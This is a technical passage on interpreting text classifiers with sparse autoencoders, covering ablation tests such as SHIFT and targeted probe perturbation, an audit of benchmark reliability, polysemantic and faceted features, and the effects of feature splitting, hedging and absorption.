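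As Le Bail and colleagues removed more concepts from a group, accuracy fell steadily with ClassifSAE. With the TopK SAE, accuracy fell less at first, but the total drop was about the same once they had removed the whole group. They attribute this to redundancy, since concepts that activate on the same articles can substitute for each other until all of them are removed. A researcher who removed the TopK features one at a time would have underestimated their importance.

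This experiment nearly tests for sharing, but it reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't show which classes were damaged. The company-and-product feature would be in the Business group, and removing it would also damage predictions for Sci/Tech articles. Overall accuracy would reveal damage outside Business only if the loss were very large. If a classifier with 94% accuracy lost every correct Business prediction and nothing else, its accuracy would fall by about 24 points, so a larger drop would have to include other classes. It is much better to report accuracy separately for each class.

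### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Sometimes a researcher knows in advance that two kinds of evidence should be separate. Marks and colleagues' SHIFT method removes an unwanted cue from a classifier by ablation, without retraining it. Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test that uses short biographies labelled with profession and gender.

They first train a probe on a deliberately biased set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe can use gender, profession or both. Next they find the SAE features with the largest probe attribution scores for gender, set them to zero, and test the probe on a balanced set containing men and women from both professions. If the SAE represents gender separately, the probe should become better at recognising professions, because it can no longer rely on gender.

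In Pythia-70M, a small language model, removing gender features with the best SAE raised the probe's accuracy on professor versus nurse from 72% to 91%. The probe's agreement with gender fell from 77% to 52%, close to chance. For architects and journalists, accuracy on profession rose from 63% to 88%. With the larger Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession features instead. Agreement with gender then rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses, while accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65%.

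To compare SAEs, they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$S = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{q_{\text{ideal}} - q_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$ are the probe's accuracies before and after removal, and $q_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label. If $q_{\text{ideal}}$ were 95%, an increase in the first probe's accuracy from 72% to 91% would score 0.83.

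These results show that removing features that served both labels of a probe can leave most of the intended evidence in place. The same method could remove the news agency feature from an AG News classifier. Success is easy to define for the probe, which should not infer someone's profession from their gender. It is harder to define for Business and Sci/Tech, where some of the shared evidence is legitimate.

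### Targeted probe perturbation

Karvonen and colleagues extended the idea to any set of classes with targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Using one probe per class, as for their attribution score, they remove the features with the highest positive scores for one class and measure the damage to every probe. Repeating this for each class gives a table. With invented numbers for AG News, in percentage points of accuracy lost, it might look like this:

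| Features removed | World probe | Sports probe | Business probe | Sci/Tech probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top World features | **20** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Top Sports features | 1 | **22** | 1 | 0 |
| Top Business features | 2 | 1 | **18** | 12 |
| Top Sci/Tech features | 1 | 0 | 11 | **17** |

The bold numbers are the intended damage, and the rest is spill-over. TPP reduces the table to a single score by subtracting the spill-over from the intended damage. If $D_{ij}$ is the loss in the accuracy of probe $j$ after removing the features for class $i$, the 2024 version is

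$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \max_{i}\, D_{ii} - \max_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, use means instead:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}$$

Both papers print the differences as accuracy after removal minus accuracy before. This would make good scores negative, but both papers report them as positive. The formulas above subtract accuracy after removal from accuracy before, so that good scores are positive.

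Changing from the maximum to the mean raises the score for this table from 22 − 12 = 10 points in the 2024 version to 19.25 − 2.75 = 16.5 in the 2025 version. If removing Business features lowered the Sci/Tech probe's accuracy by only 1 point, and vice versa, the scores would be 20 and 18.25. The overlap between these two classes halves the first score but lowers the second by only about a tenth. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, and the mean is better because the maximum uses only two cells of the table.

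Karvonen and colleagues tested TPP on biographies from five professions and on Amazon reviews from five product categories, using general language models rather than fine-tuned classifiers. SAEs with TopK or JumpReLU activations scored clearly higher than standard SAEs. But in a later comparison, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model scored higher than SAEs trained on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the probes on the random model were much less accurate to begin with, so the scores may not be comparable. Even so, a high TPP score isn't sufficient evidence that features are meaningful.

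### The 2026 audit

Chanin (2026) examined TPP and five other tests from SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. When TPP removed 50 features, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 23% of that. On three other SAEs, the standard deviation was between 6% and 18% of the average. It was 0.3% for a test that trains probes on the five most relevant features.

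With noise of 23%, two SAEs have to differ by at least 0.083 before a single run of each can reliably show which is better. That is almost as much as the average score. Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise, and removing 500 features reduces it to 2.8%.

Removing so many features creates a different problem, because the TPP scores, taken at face value, would then mean that more training makes an SAE worse. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them during training. With 50, 100 or 500 features removed, the scores of all four fell as training went on, although the SAEs were getting better at reconstructing the model's activations. The scores rose when ten or fewer features were removed.

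A third test used artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could measure how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. With ten features removed, TPP scores had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.03). With 500 removed, the correlation was 0.60, but it was higher (0.71) for groups of features that the SAEs were too small to represent explicitly. On the automated version of SHIFT, an SAE that was perfect by construction scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones when ten features were removed, and with 500 removed, the correlation between score and quality was −0.64.

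Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs, and his evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that ablation itself is unreliable. When he shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each feature had the wrong one, its TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004, which shows that the test does respond to what the features do. His results concern the use of one score to rank SAEs, whereas studying shared features requires the table from which the score is computed. The individual cells of that table are presumably at least as noisy as the score, so it makes sense to repeat the experiment with several seeds and report the spread for each cell.

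### When spill-over is not a fault

A less noisy version of TPP would still have a problem, because its formula subtracts all spill-over, whatever the cause. In the table above, removing the top Business features lowers the Sci/Tech probe's accuracy by 12 points. The SAE may have mixed unrelated Business and Sci/Tech evidence in the same features, or the classifier may use a company-and-product feature for both classes, which the SAE has correctly found.

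In the second case, a less accurate SAE could get a higher TPP score. Suppose another SAE splits the company-and-product feature in two, with one half active only on Business articles and the other only on Sci/Tech articles. Removing either half would mainly damage the probe for that half's class. This SAE would therefore score higher, even though its features would not show that the classifier represents the two kinds of article in the same way.

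This concern applies to the classes in SAEBench. Its five product categories include both "electronics" and "cell phones and accessories", and a feature for chargers would be good evidence for either. Among the professions, accountants and attorneys probably have more in common with each other than with dentists. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their tests depend on human ideas of what an SAE should learn, which may not match the model's own representations.

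A few large overlaps and many small ones can also produce the same single score. If every off-diagonal cell in the table were 2.75, the mean version would still give 16.5 points. Spill-over of 2.75 points everywhere would suggest that removing any group of features does some general damage. The table instead has 11 and 12 points between Business and Sci/Tech and almost none elsewhere, which suggests that those two classes in particular share features. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features with similar activation rates gives an estimate of the general damage. Any spill-over above that level needs an explanation, which can be sought in the texts that activate the removed features.

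### Training a network to have fewer class-specific units

TPP treats separate features for separate classes as desirable. One can test whether a classifier needs them by changing its training instead of removing features afterwards. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They added the average class selectivity index of the network's units to the training loss, multiplied by a constant that could reward or penalise selectivity.

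In ResNet20 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every case.

An image network can therefore work well when most of its units respond to several classes, and forcing units to specialise can harm it. This is a good reason not to treat shared features as a defect. Finding class-specific units in an ordinary network also doesn't show that they help, because the network might have been just as accurate without them.

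The results are weaker evidence about text transformers. These image networks learned their classes from scratch, while BERT starts fine-tuning with many features from pretraining. The selectivity index is also computed for individual units. A transformer's hidden state can represent a class along a direction that involves hundreds of coordinates, so every coordinate could have low selectivity while some directions remained specific to one class. In fact, the classes must be distinguishable along such directions for the output layer to separate them. A closer test would be to fine-tune BERT on AG News with the same penalty on its feed-forward neurons, then measure the selectivity of both the neurons and the SAE features.

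## Related meanings or unrelated ones: what a shared feature responds to

Ablation can show that Business and Sci/Tech both depend on a feature, but not whether it has one meaning relevant to both classes or two unrelated ones. Reading the ten or twenty texts that activate the feature most strongly is an unreliable way to find out.

### Filters in convolutional classifiers

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) studied this problem in an older kind of network, the convolutional classifier, which slides a set of filters over the text. Each filter scores every short sequence of words, and only its highest score goes on to the output layer. Jacovi and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of films, electronic products and businesses.

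Every filter has a highest-scoring sequence in every text, even if nothing in the text is relevant to it. In one short product review, a filter's best match was the word "my" preceded by two padding tokens. To separate such accidental matches from deliberate ones, Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold. They first assigned the filter to the class for which it has the largest output weight. They then calculated the purity of each possible threshold $t$:

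$$\text{purity}(t) = \frac{\text{texts scoring at least } t \text{ that the model assigns to the filter's class}}{\text{all texts scoring at least } t}$$

The threshold is the lowest value with a purity of at least 0.75. On film reviews, setting scores below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the scores and slightly improved accuracy, so the low scores were apparently not useful.

This method needs a change to handle shared features. In the earlier example, the company-and-product feature fires on 1,000 articles, of which the classifier assigns 510 to Business and 450 to Sci/Tech, so its purity for Business is 0.51. If no threshold raises this to 0.75, the method discards the feature as uninformative. Counting both Business and Sci/Tech as matches gives a purity of 0.96.

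Jacovi and colleagues then examined the sequences above the threshold. A sequence's score is the sum of one score per word, so they grouped sequences by how much each word contributed. For one filter trained on business reviews, this produced two clusters, with 83% and 17% of the sequences:

| Sequence | First word | Second word | Third word | Total | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | Large |
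| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | Large |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | Small |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | Small |

In the large cluster, the last word usually contributes most. In the small one, nearly all of the score comes from "go wrong", which is mostly praise in these reviews because it usually follows "can't" or "won't".

A short list of top examples can easily miss the small cluster. If the two patterns were equally strong, the top five sequences would all come from the large cluster 39% of the time. A list that included both would show similar totals but not the different words that produced them. These classifiers had only two classes, though, so the experiment doesn't include a filter that supports two topics.

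Top examples can be even more misleading in transformers. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". When they searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would conclude that the neuron detects part of a German word.

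### Faceted and polysemantic features

A feature that responds to several kinds of text is polysemantic only if their meanings are unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons. A neuron that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic. By this standard, Jacovi and colleagues' filter is probably faceted, since both of its patterns express approval.

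Gurnee and colleagues admit that their definition is subjective, because no one has formally defined "shared meaning". Their search for neurons that respond to the names of athletes in particular sports shows the difficulty. Most of the neurons they found respond to anything about the sport, but the hockey neuron seems to respond to Canada. In an AG News classifier, a neuron like this might activate on hockey reports in Sports and on Canadian politics in World. It would look polysemantic if one described it as "hockey and elections" but not as "Canada".

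Any two things have something in common if the description is vague enough. Penalty kicks and oil prices, for example, are both "things in the news". It is reasonable to require that a common description predict which other texts activate the feature. A Canada feature should also activate on an article about Canadian timber exports. "Things in the news" fails this requirement because most news won't activate a feature for penalty kicks and oil prices. The requirement rules out descriptions that fit everything, though some subjectivity remains.

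### Clustering the texts

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, groups a neuron's activating texts by what the neuron responded to in each of them. Let $h$ be the vector that the neuron receives and $w$ its input weights. The neuron embedding is the product of the two, coordinate by coordinate:

$$e = h \odot w$$

The coordinates of $e$ sum to the input of the neuron's activation function. So $e$ splits that input into one part per coordinate of the hidden state, much as we can split a filter's score into one part per word.

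Suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 0). A text about penalty kicks gives it the vector (3, 0, 3), and one about oil prices gives it (0, 3, 3). The weighted sum is 3 for each text. The original vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share a value in the third coordinate, which the neuron ignores. The neuron embeddings, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), have a similarity of zero, so they clearly separate the two meanings.

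Foote applied this method to every neuron in GPT-2 small. For each neuron, he used up to 100 texts that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. He took the first 100 he found instead of the strongest 100 to get more variety. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. An algorithm repeatedly merges the closest clusters until all remaining clusters are more than 0.5 apart. Compared with clustering the original vectors, this method reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between them from 0.63 to 0.73.

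The order in which clusters merge helps to tell related meanings from unrelated ones. One neuron had six clusters, and two of them, both about numbers of events, were close together. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and the common one had almost 50 times as many texts. The rare behaviour would barely affect an average similarity score such as ConceptSim, because only about 4% of the pairs would contain one text from each behaviour.

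For a class-shared feature, it is also worth counting the classes within each cluster. Here are three invented features, each active on 100 articles:

| Feature | Cluster | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget launches | Phones | 0 | 28 | 32 |
| | Games consoles | 0 | 17 | 23 |
| Technology companies | Profits and share prices | 0 | 46 | 4 |
| | New products | 0 | 6 | 44 |
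| Penalty kicks and oil prices | Penalty kicks | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| | Oil prices | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Each cluster of the gadget feature contains many articles from both Business and Sci/Tech, which is good evidence that the feature has a meaning relevant to both classes. The clusters of the other two features divide almost perfectly by class, but for different reasons. One feature responds to penalty kicks and oil prices, which are unrelated. The other is faceted, because it responds to technology companies, a single subject with a business side and a technical side. Separate clusters therefore don't rule out a common meaning, and one still has to read the texts or check how far apart the clusters are.

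Foote gives a clear example of a feature with one meaning and several classes, although it comes from a network that recognises handwritten digits. He trained an SAE on this network with an extra penalty for features that respond to dissimilar inputs. One of its features detects lines or curves along the middle of the image. It raises the probability of 9, 6 and 4 and, to a lesser extent, 7 and 8. All its examples form a single cluster, with an average distance of only 0.01. However, replacing the network's activations with this SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for an SAE trained without the penalty.

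### Clustering written explanations

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use language models to find a neuron's meanings. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron, describes everything in them that might cause the activation, and splits its descriptions into single conditions. An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. One condition from each group becomes an explanation, which GPT-4o tries to improve in up to five rounds. Another model uses each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new texts, and the explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rounds of revision raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.51.

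Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four Llama layers they examined, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These figures probably overstate how polysemantic the neurons are, because some of the meanings counted separately are closely related. One Llama neuron's three meanings are the town of Rolla, towns known for a particular institution, and towns of any kind. Another neuron's six meanings include code comments, faulty code and unfinished code. These two neurons look faceted at most. The neurons studied may also be atypical, since Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active ones in each layer.

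Because the method clusters explanations instead of texts, the number of clusters doesn't show how many texts each meaning covers. But the score could help decide whether several meanings are one. If "names of towns" predicts the neuron's activations as well as the three separate explanations together, one explanation is enough.

### Strong and weak activations

A feature's meaning can change with the strength of its activation. Kerrigan and colleagues illustrate this with two features from their AG News SAE. The strongest activations of one feature mainly concern nuclear weapons. Its activations between 1.58 and 2.02 seem to concern international conflict in general, including troops in Afghanistan and a threat from Pakistan. This second topic is broader but related, since nuclear weapons are part of international conflict. All the weaker examples that Kerrigan and colleagues show are World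 articles, so including them wouldn't make the feature look shared between classes.

The Space Shuttle feature's weak examples are more varied. The six strong examples are all Sci/Tech articles about space shuttles. The six weaker ones, with activations between 1.94 and 2.82, include two about space probes, one about Star Trek fans, and two World articles. One World article is clearly related, as it is about SpaceShipOne, a private spacecraft, while the other is the unrelated story with the word "shuttled". Counting weak activations would make the feature look more shared between Sci/Tech and World, partly because of a common subject and partly because "shuttled" happens to look like "shuttle".

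The remaining weak example mentions the USS Enterprise, which Kerrigan and colleagues take to be the aircraft carrier. However, the article compares something to the Enterprise and is labelled Sci/Tech, so it may well mean the Star Trek starship. In that case it would be another article about spacecraft, though fictional ones. A snippet of a few words isn't always enough to decide whether two uses are related.

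Foote's cutoff of 75% of the maximum would exclude the weaker examples of the Space Shuttle feature, whose activations reach about 8. A better method is to take texts from several ranges of activation and cluster them together. If the weaker examples form a separate cluster with an unrelated meaning, one can check whether the second class appears only there. Removing the feature from those texts would show whether the weak activations affect the predictions.

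### How well activations separate classes

Another approach compares the full distribution of a feature's activations for each class. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that a neuron may respond to several classes and still keep them apart, if it responds at a different strength to each. Their concept separability score measures this:

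$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{H(M_j) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_{j,i})}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $f_{j,i}$ is the distribution of feature $j$'s activations on class $i$, $M_j$ is the average of these distributions over the $k$ classes, and $H$ is entropy in bits. The score is 0 if all classes have the same distribution and 1 if no two distributions overlap. Averaging over all features gives a score for the layer. Fereidouni and colleagues compared coordinates of the hidden state in Gemma 2 2B with features from two SAEs:

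| | AG News | DBpedia | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the hidden state | 0.366 | 0.405 | 0.322 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.650 | 0.621 | 0.431 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.446 |

SAE features separate the classes much better, especially on AG News. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude from this that the features are less polysemantic, but that doesn't necessarily follow. The "concepts" in their AG News experiment are the four news categories, so the score measures how well a feature separates categories, not whether its meanings are related.

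Suppose a gadget feature activates at the same strength on every Business and Sci/Tech article and is inactive on the rest. Its score is 0.71. A second feature activates at a strength of 3 on every Sports article because of penalty kicks, and at a strength of 1 on every Business article because of oil prices. Its two meanings are unrelated, but it gets a higher score, 0.87, because its strength distinguishes Sports from Business.

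Fereidouni and colleagues set a feature's score to 1 when all of its activations fall in one class, and this rule may also favour SAEs. Without it, a feature that activated at a constant strength on every Business article and nothing else would score only 0.64. A large SAE may have many rare features that happen to activate on only one class, and each would raise the average. Reporting the average without these features would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

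The separability score does predict how precisely one can suppress a class. Fereidouni and colleagues reduce each activation in proportion to how typical it is of the target class, instead of setting the whole feature to zero. If an activation is equally typical of Business and Sci/Tech and never occurs in the other classes, suppressing Business halves it. They measured the accuracy lost on the target class minus the average loss on the others. On AG News, this difference was 0.35 for the hidden state and 0.60 for the larger SAE. Across datasets and models, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with the average result of four such partial methods, compared with 0.66 for setting features to zero.

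Larger SAEs don't always separate classes better. In an earlier version of the paper, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) reported that increasing the SAE from 16,000 to 65,000 features lowered the score from 0.386 to 0.219 on SST-2, a two-class set of film-review sentences. Using fewer active features per text usually raised the score, but sometimes lowered it.

### Which unrelated meanings share a feature

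If superposition causes some polysemantic features, it should favour certain combinations of meanings. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between overlapping features A and B. Alternating interference occurs when only one is present and the model has to distinguish A from B. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are present and the model has to detect both rather than an unusually strong A. Small experimental networks tolerate a good deal of alternating interference but avoid simultaneous interference, which is harder to correct.

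If A and B are independent and each appears in a proportion $p$ of texts, exactly one appears in $2p(1-p)$ of texts and both appear in $p^2$. When $p$ is 20%, these figures are 32% and 4%. When $p$ is 1%, they are 1.98% and 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature also falls with $p$, but only in proportion to it. Simultaneous interference is therefore negligible compared with the benefit when features are rare, and it doesn't arise when they never appear together. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a neuron that represents both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. Other features already indicate whether the text is code or a novel, so the model can use them to determine which meaning applies.

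Penalty kicks and oil prices are good candidates for sharing a feature because they rarely appear in the same news article, unlike company profits and new products, which often appear together. This suggests that features with unrelated meanings should mostly connect classes that the model seldom confuses, such as Sports and Business. Features shared by easily confused classes, such as Business and Sci/Tech, should more often have a common meaning.

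Combining two rare topics from the same class may harm classification even less. If one feature represents both hostage-taking and foreign elections, the classifier can mix them up without harming its classification, since both support World. Superposition might then produce mostly class-specific features with several meanings, and few shared ones. One could test the prediction by clustering the texts that activate each class-shared feature, finding the proportion of features with unrelated clusters for each pair of classes, and comparing it with how often the model confuses that pair.

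QPM, an image classifier by Norrenbrock and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence. It represents each of 200 bird species with five features from a set of only 50, so each feature is used for 20 species on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues think this simple assignment of features to classes probably prevents superposition, but they still expect some features to be polysemantic. They consider such features hard to measure, so they did not measure how well individual features match human concepts. If some features are polysemantic, one cause could be that so many species share each feature.

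Similar species share more features in QPM. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared the features of the 25 pairs of species that people had described most similarly. Their result implies that two such species share, on average, a little over two of their five features, whereas random assignment would give an average of 0.5. Shiny and bronzed cowbirds share four features, and the fifth distinguishes them by the bronzed cowbird's red eye.

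Shared features can also lead a model to confuse classes. In a version of QPM trained on everyday photographs, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features but have different features for the head. The black and tan coonhound has both head features, so QPM can confuse the breeds when a photograph shows mainly the head.

These results only weakly support the part of the prediction about easily confused classes, because QPM chooses features that correlate with each class, which favours giving similar classes the same features. The results don't show whether unrelated meanings tend to connect dissimilar classes.

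### Cues from the data

A shared feature can also have one clear meaning that is unrelated to the articles' subject. Le Bail and colleagues give the example of a World concept that responded to a news agency's mark. If the agency supplied many stories for both World and Sports, a feature for its mark could rank high for both. Its activating texts might form one tight cluster because the feature has a single meaning, but the clustering methods would not reveal that this meaning is a poor reason to choose either class.

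A better test is to change the cue while keeping the subject. Norrenbrock and colleagues do this with TravelingBirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Each species has its own type of background in the training images but random types in the test images, so a model that relies on the background will do badly on the test images. For a news classifier, one could remove the agency's mark from each article, or randomly swap the marks of different agencies, and measure the feature's activation and the class probabilities again. If the feature stops activating when the mark is gone, it responds to the mark. If the predictions also change, the classifier relies on the mark.

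Editing whole articles is important for this test. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that a snippet copied from an article may not reproduce the original activation, because the rest of the article affects it.

Padding is simpler to check. If the second class disappears from the count when padding tokens are excluded, the sharing was an artefact. Transformer classifiers normally prevent other tokens from attending to padding, and in that case activations at padding positions can't affect the prediction.

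Mislabelled articles are harder to identify. If a feature looks shared when articles are grouped by true label but class-specific when they are grouped by predicted label, either the model or the labels could be wrong. Norrenbrock and colleagues faced this problem with a photograph labelled as a Rottweiler that QPM classified as a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog. The Greater Swiss Mountain Dog features were active in the expected parts of the image, while most of the Rottweiler features were barely active, which suggested that the label was wrong.

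The same comparison applies to an article labelled Sci/Tech that the model assigns to Business. If features specific to Business are strongly active and those specific to Sci/Tech are not, the label may be wrong. If both groups are active, the article is more likely to be borderline. Either way, someone should read the article before changing its label, since the activations only show what the classifier has learned to associate with each class.

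## When the extraction method creates or hides sharing

The number of shared features found with an SAE depends on its size and training objective, so two researchers could get very different counts from the same classifier without either making a mistake.

### Dictionary size

A small SAE might have one feature for the technology business where a larger one has separate features for chips, software and mergers. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw it in 2023, when a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three narrower features in a larger SAE.

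Feature splitting can change the number of shared features even if the classifier stays the same. In this invented example, each of 1,000 articles activates the single feature of the small SAE and exactly one of the three features of the large SAE. A class counts as sharing a feature if more than 25% of the articles that activate the feature belong to that class.

| | World | Business | Sci/Tech | Classes above 25% |
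|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small SAE** | | | | |
| Technology business | 40 | 510 | 450 | Business, Sci/Tech |
| **Large SAE** | | | | |
| Chips | 10 | 60 | 240 | Sci/Tech |
| Software | 10 | 110 | 190 | Business, Sci/Tech |
| Mergers | 20 | 340 | 20 | Business |

With the small SAE, all the features in the example are shared. With the large one, only one in three is.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

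Their first experiment added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added feature supplies information it lacked; if reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates something already there. The cosine similarity between decoder directions predicted the outcome fairly well, so they used 0.7 as the dividing line for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE lowered its error by almost 10%, which shows that it was incomplete.

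Some of the other features in the larger SAE each resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so only one is active for each coloured shape. Training for sparsity favours the nine-feature solution, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

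To find such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. However, the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

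A larger SAE can also create shared features by combining features that a smaller SAE keeps separate. A small SAE might have a technology feature that supports Sci/Tech and a profits feature that supports Business. If a larger SAE adds a feature for the profits of technology companies, its direction may contain both the technology and profits directions, and the feature will then rank high for both classes.

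Leask and colleagues also measured how the TPP score changes with SAE size. If larger SAEs mostly split shared features along class lines, spill-over should decrease and the score should rise. On two datasets, the score tended to fall instead, though not steadily. This may be because they removed at most 50 features, which probably hold less of a class's evidence in a larger SAE. The trend is weak evidence anyway, because Chanin found TPP too unreliable for comparing SAEs.

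They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. For shared features, reporting the results for all the sizes would be better. One can also group features with similar decoder directions and count how many groups, rather than single features, are used for two classes. In the example above, this might group chips, software and mergers together again.

### Too few features, or too few active at once

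An SAE that is too small can mix evidence for different classes. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if an SAE has no room for one of two correlated features, it tends to add a little of the missing feature to the one it keeps, an effect called hedging.

A calculation based on one of their examples shows why. Suppose an SAE has room for only one feature. In 30% of articles, the hidden state contains only "company", and in another 10% it contains both "company" and "product launch". Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. If the SAE feature points along "company", the average squared error is 0.10, because the SAE misses "product launch" whenever it occurs. If the feature turns 17 degrees towards "product launch", the error falls to 0.07. Training therefore favours a feature with a component of 0.96 along "company" and 0.29 along "product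 launch".

Now suppose "company" raises only the Business logit, by 1, and "product launch" raises only the Sci/Tech logit, by 2. The mixed feature then raises Business by 0.96 and Sci/Tech by 0.58. Both increases are above its mean effect on the four classes, so it looks shared even though each of its components raises only one class's logit.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old directions moved along the new ones more than expected by chance. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

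Allowing too few active features has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from five features, with two active on average. An SAE that used two on average recovered all five. When they lowered the SAE's average to 1.8, four of its features each absorbed part of the fifth, because it was correlated with them. If the correlation was negative, they absorbed that part with a negative sign.

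Negative mixing is a particular concern in news classification because each article has only one class, so evidence for Sports and evidence for Business seldom occur together. An SAE with too small a $K$ could therefore learn Sports features that count against Business more strongly than anything in the classifier does.

An SAE that mixes features can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features, so this error does not reveal the problem. In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five active features. The trained SAE mixed features and had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the correct features. The average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions is a better warning sign, as it was lowest when the SAE used the right number of active features. Kerrigan and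 colleagues set $K$ to 8 for AG News. Training more SAEs with values such as 4, 16 and 32 and comparing this similarity would help show whether 8 is too low.

Features common enough to span two classes may be especially hard to recover. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed a simplified SAE mathematically and found that it generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions, so they mostly cancel. The SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest feature look strongest. Their proof assumes all features are equally sparse, so it does not cover a broad feature among thousands of rare ones. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about concluding that a broad shared feature is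 absent.

### Absorption

Using a larger SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found absorption while looking for features that detect a word's first letter.

One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for the word itself fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main feature, so it contributed a similar amount in the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name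 the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the feature except for the "starts with S" part of its direction, there was no significant effect.

Absorption occurs because it makes the SAE sparser at no cost in accuracy. Suppose a general feature is present whenever a specific one is. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that only the general feature is present, and $p_{11}$ the probability that both are. If the specific SAE feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general one's direction, the general SAE feature can fire at $1-\delta$ instead of 1 when both are present. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the average total activation is

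$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

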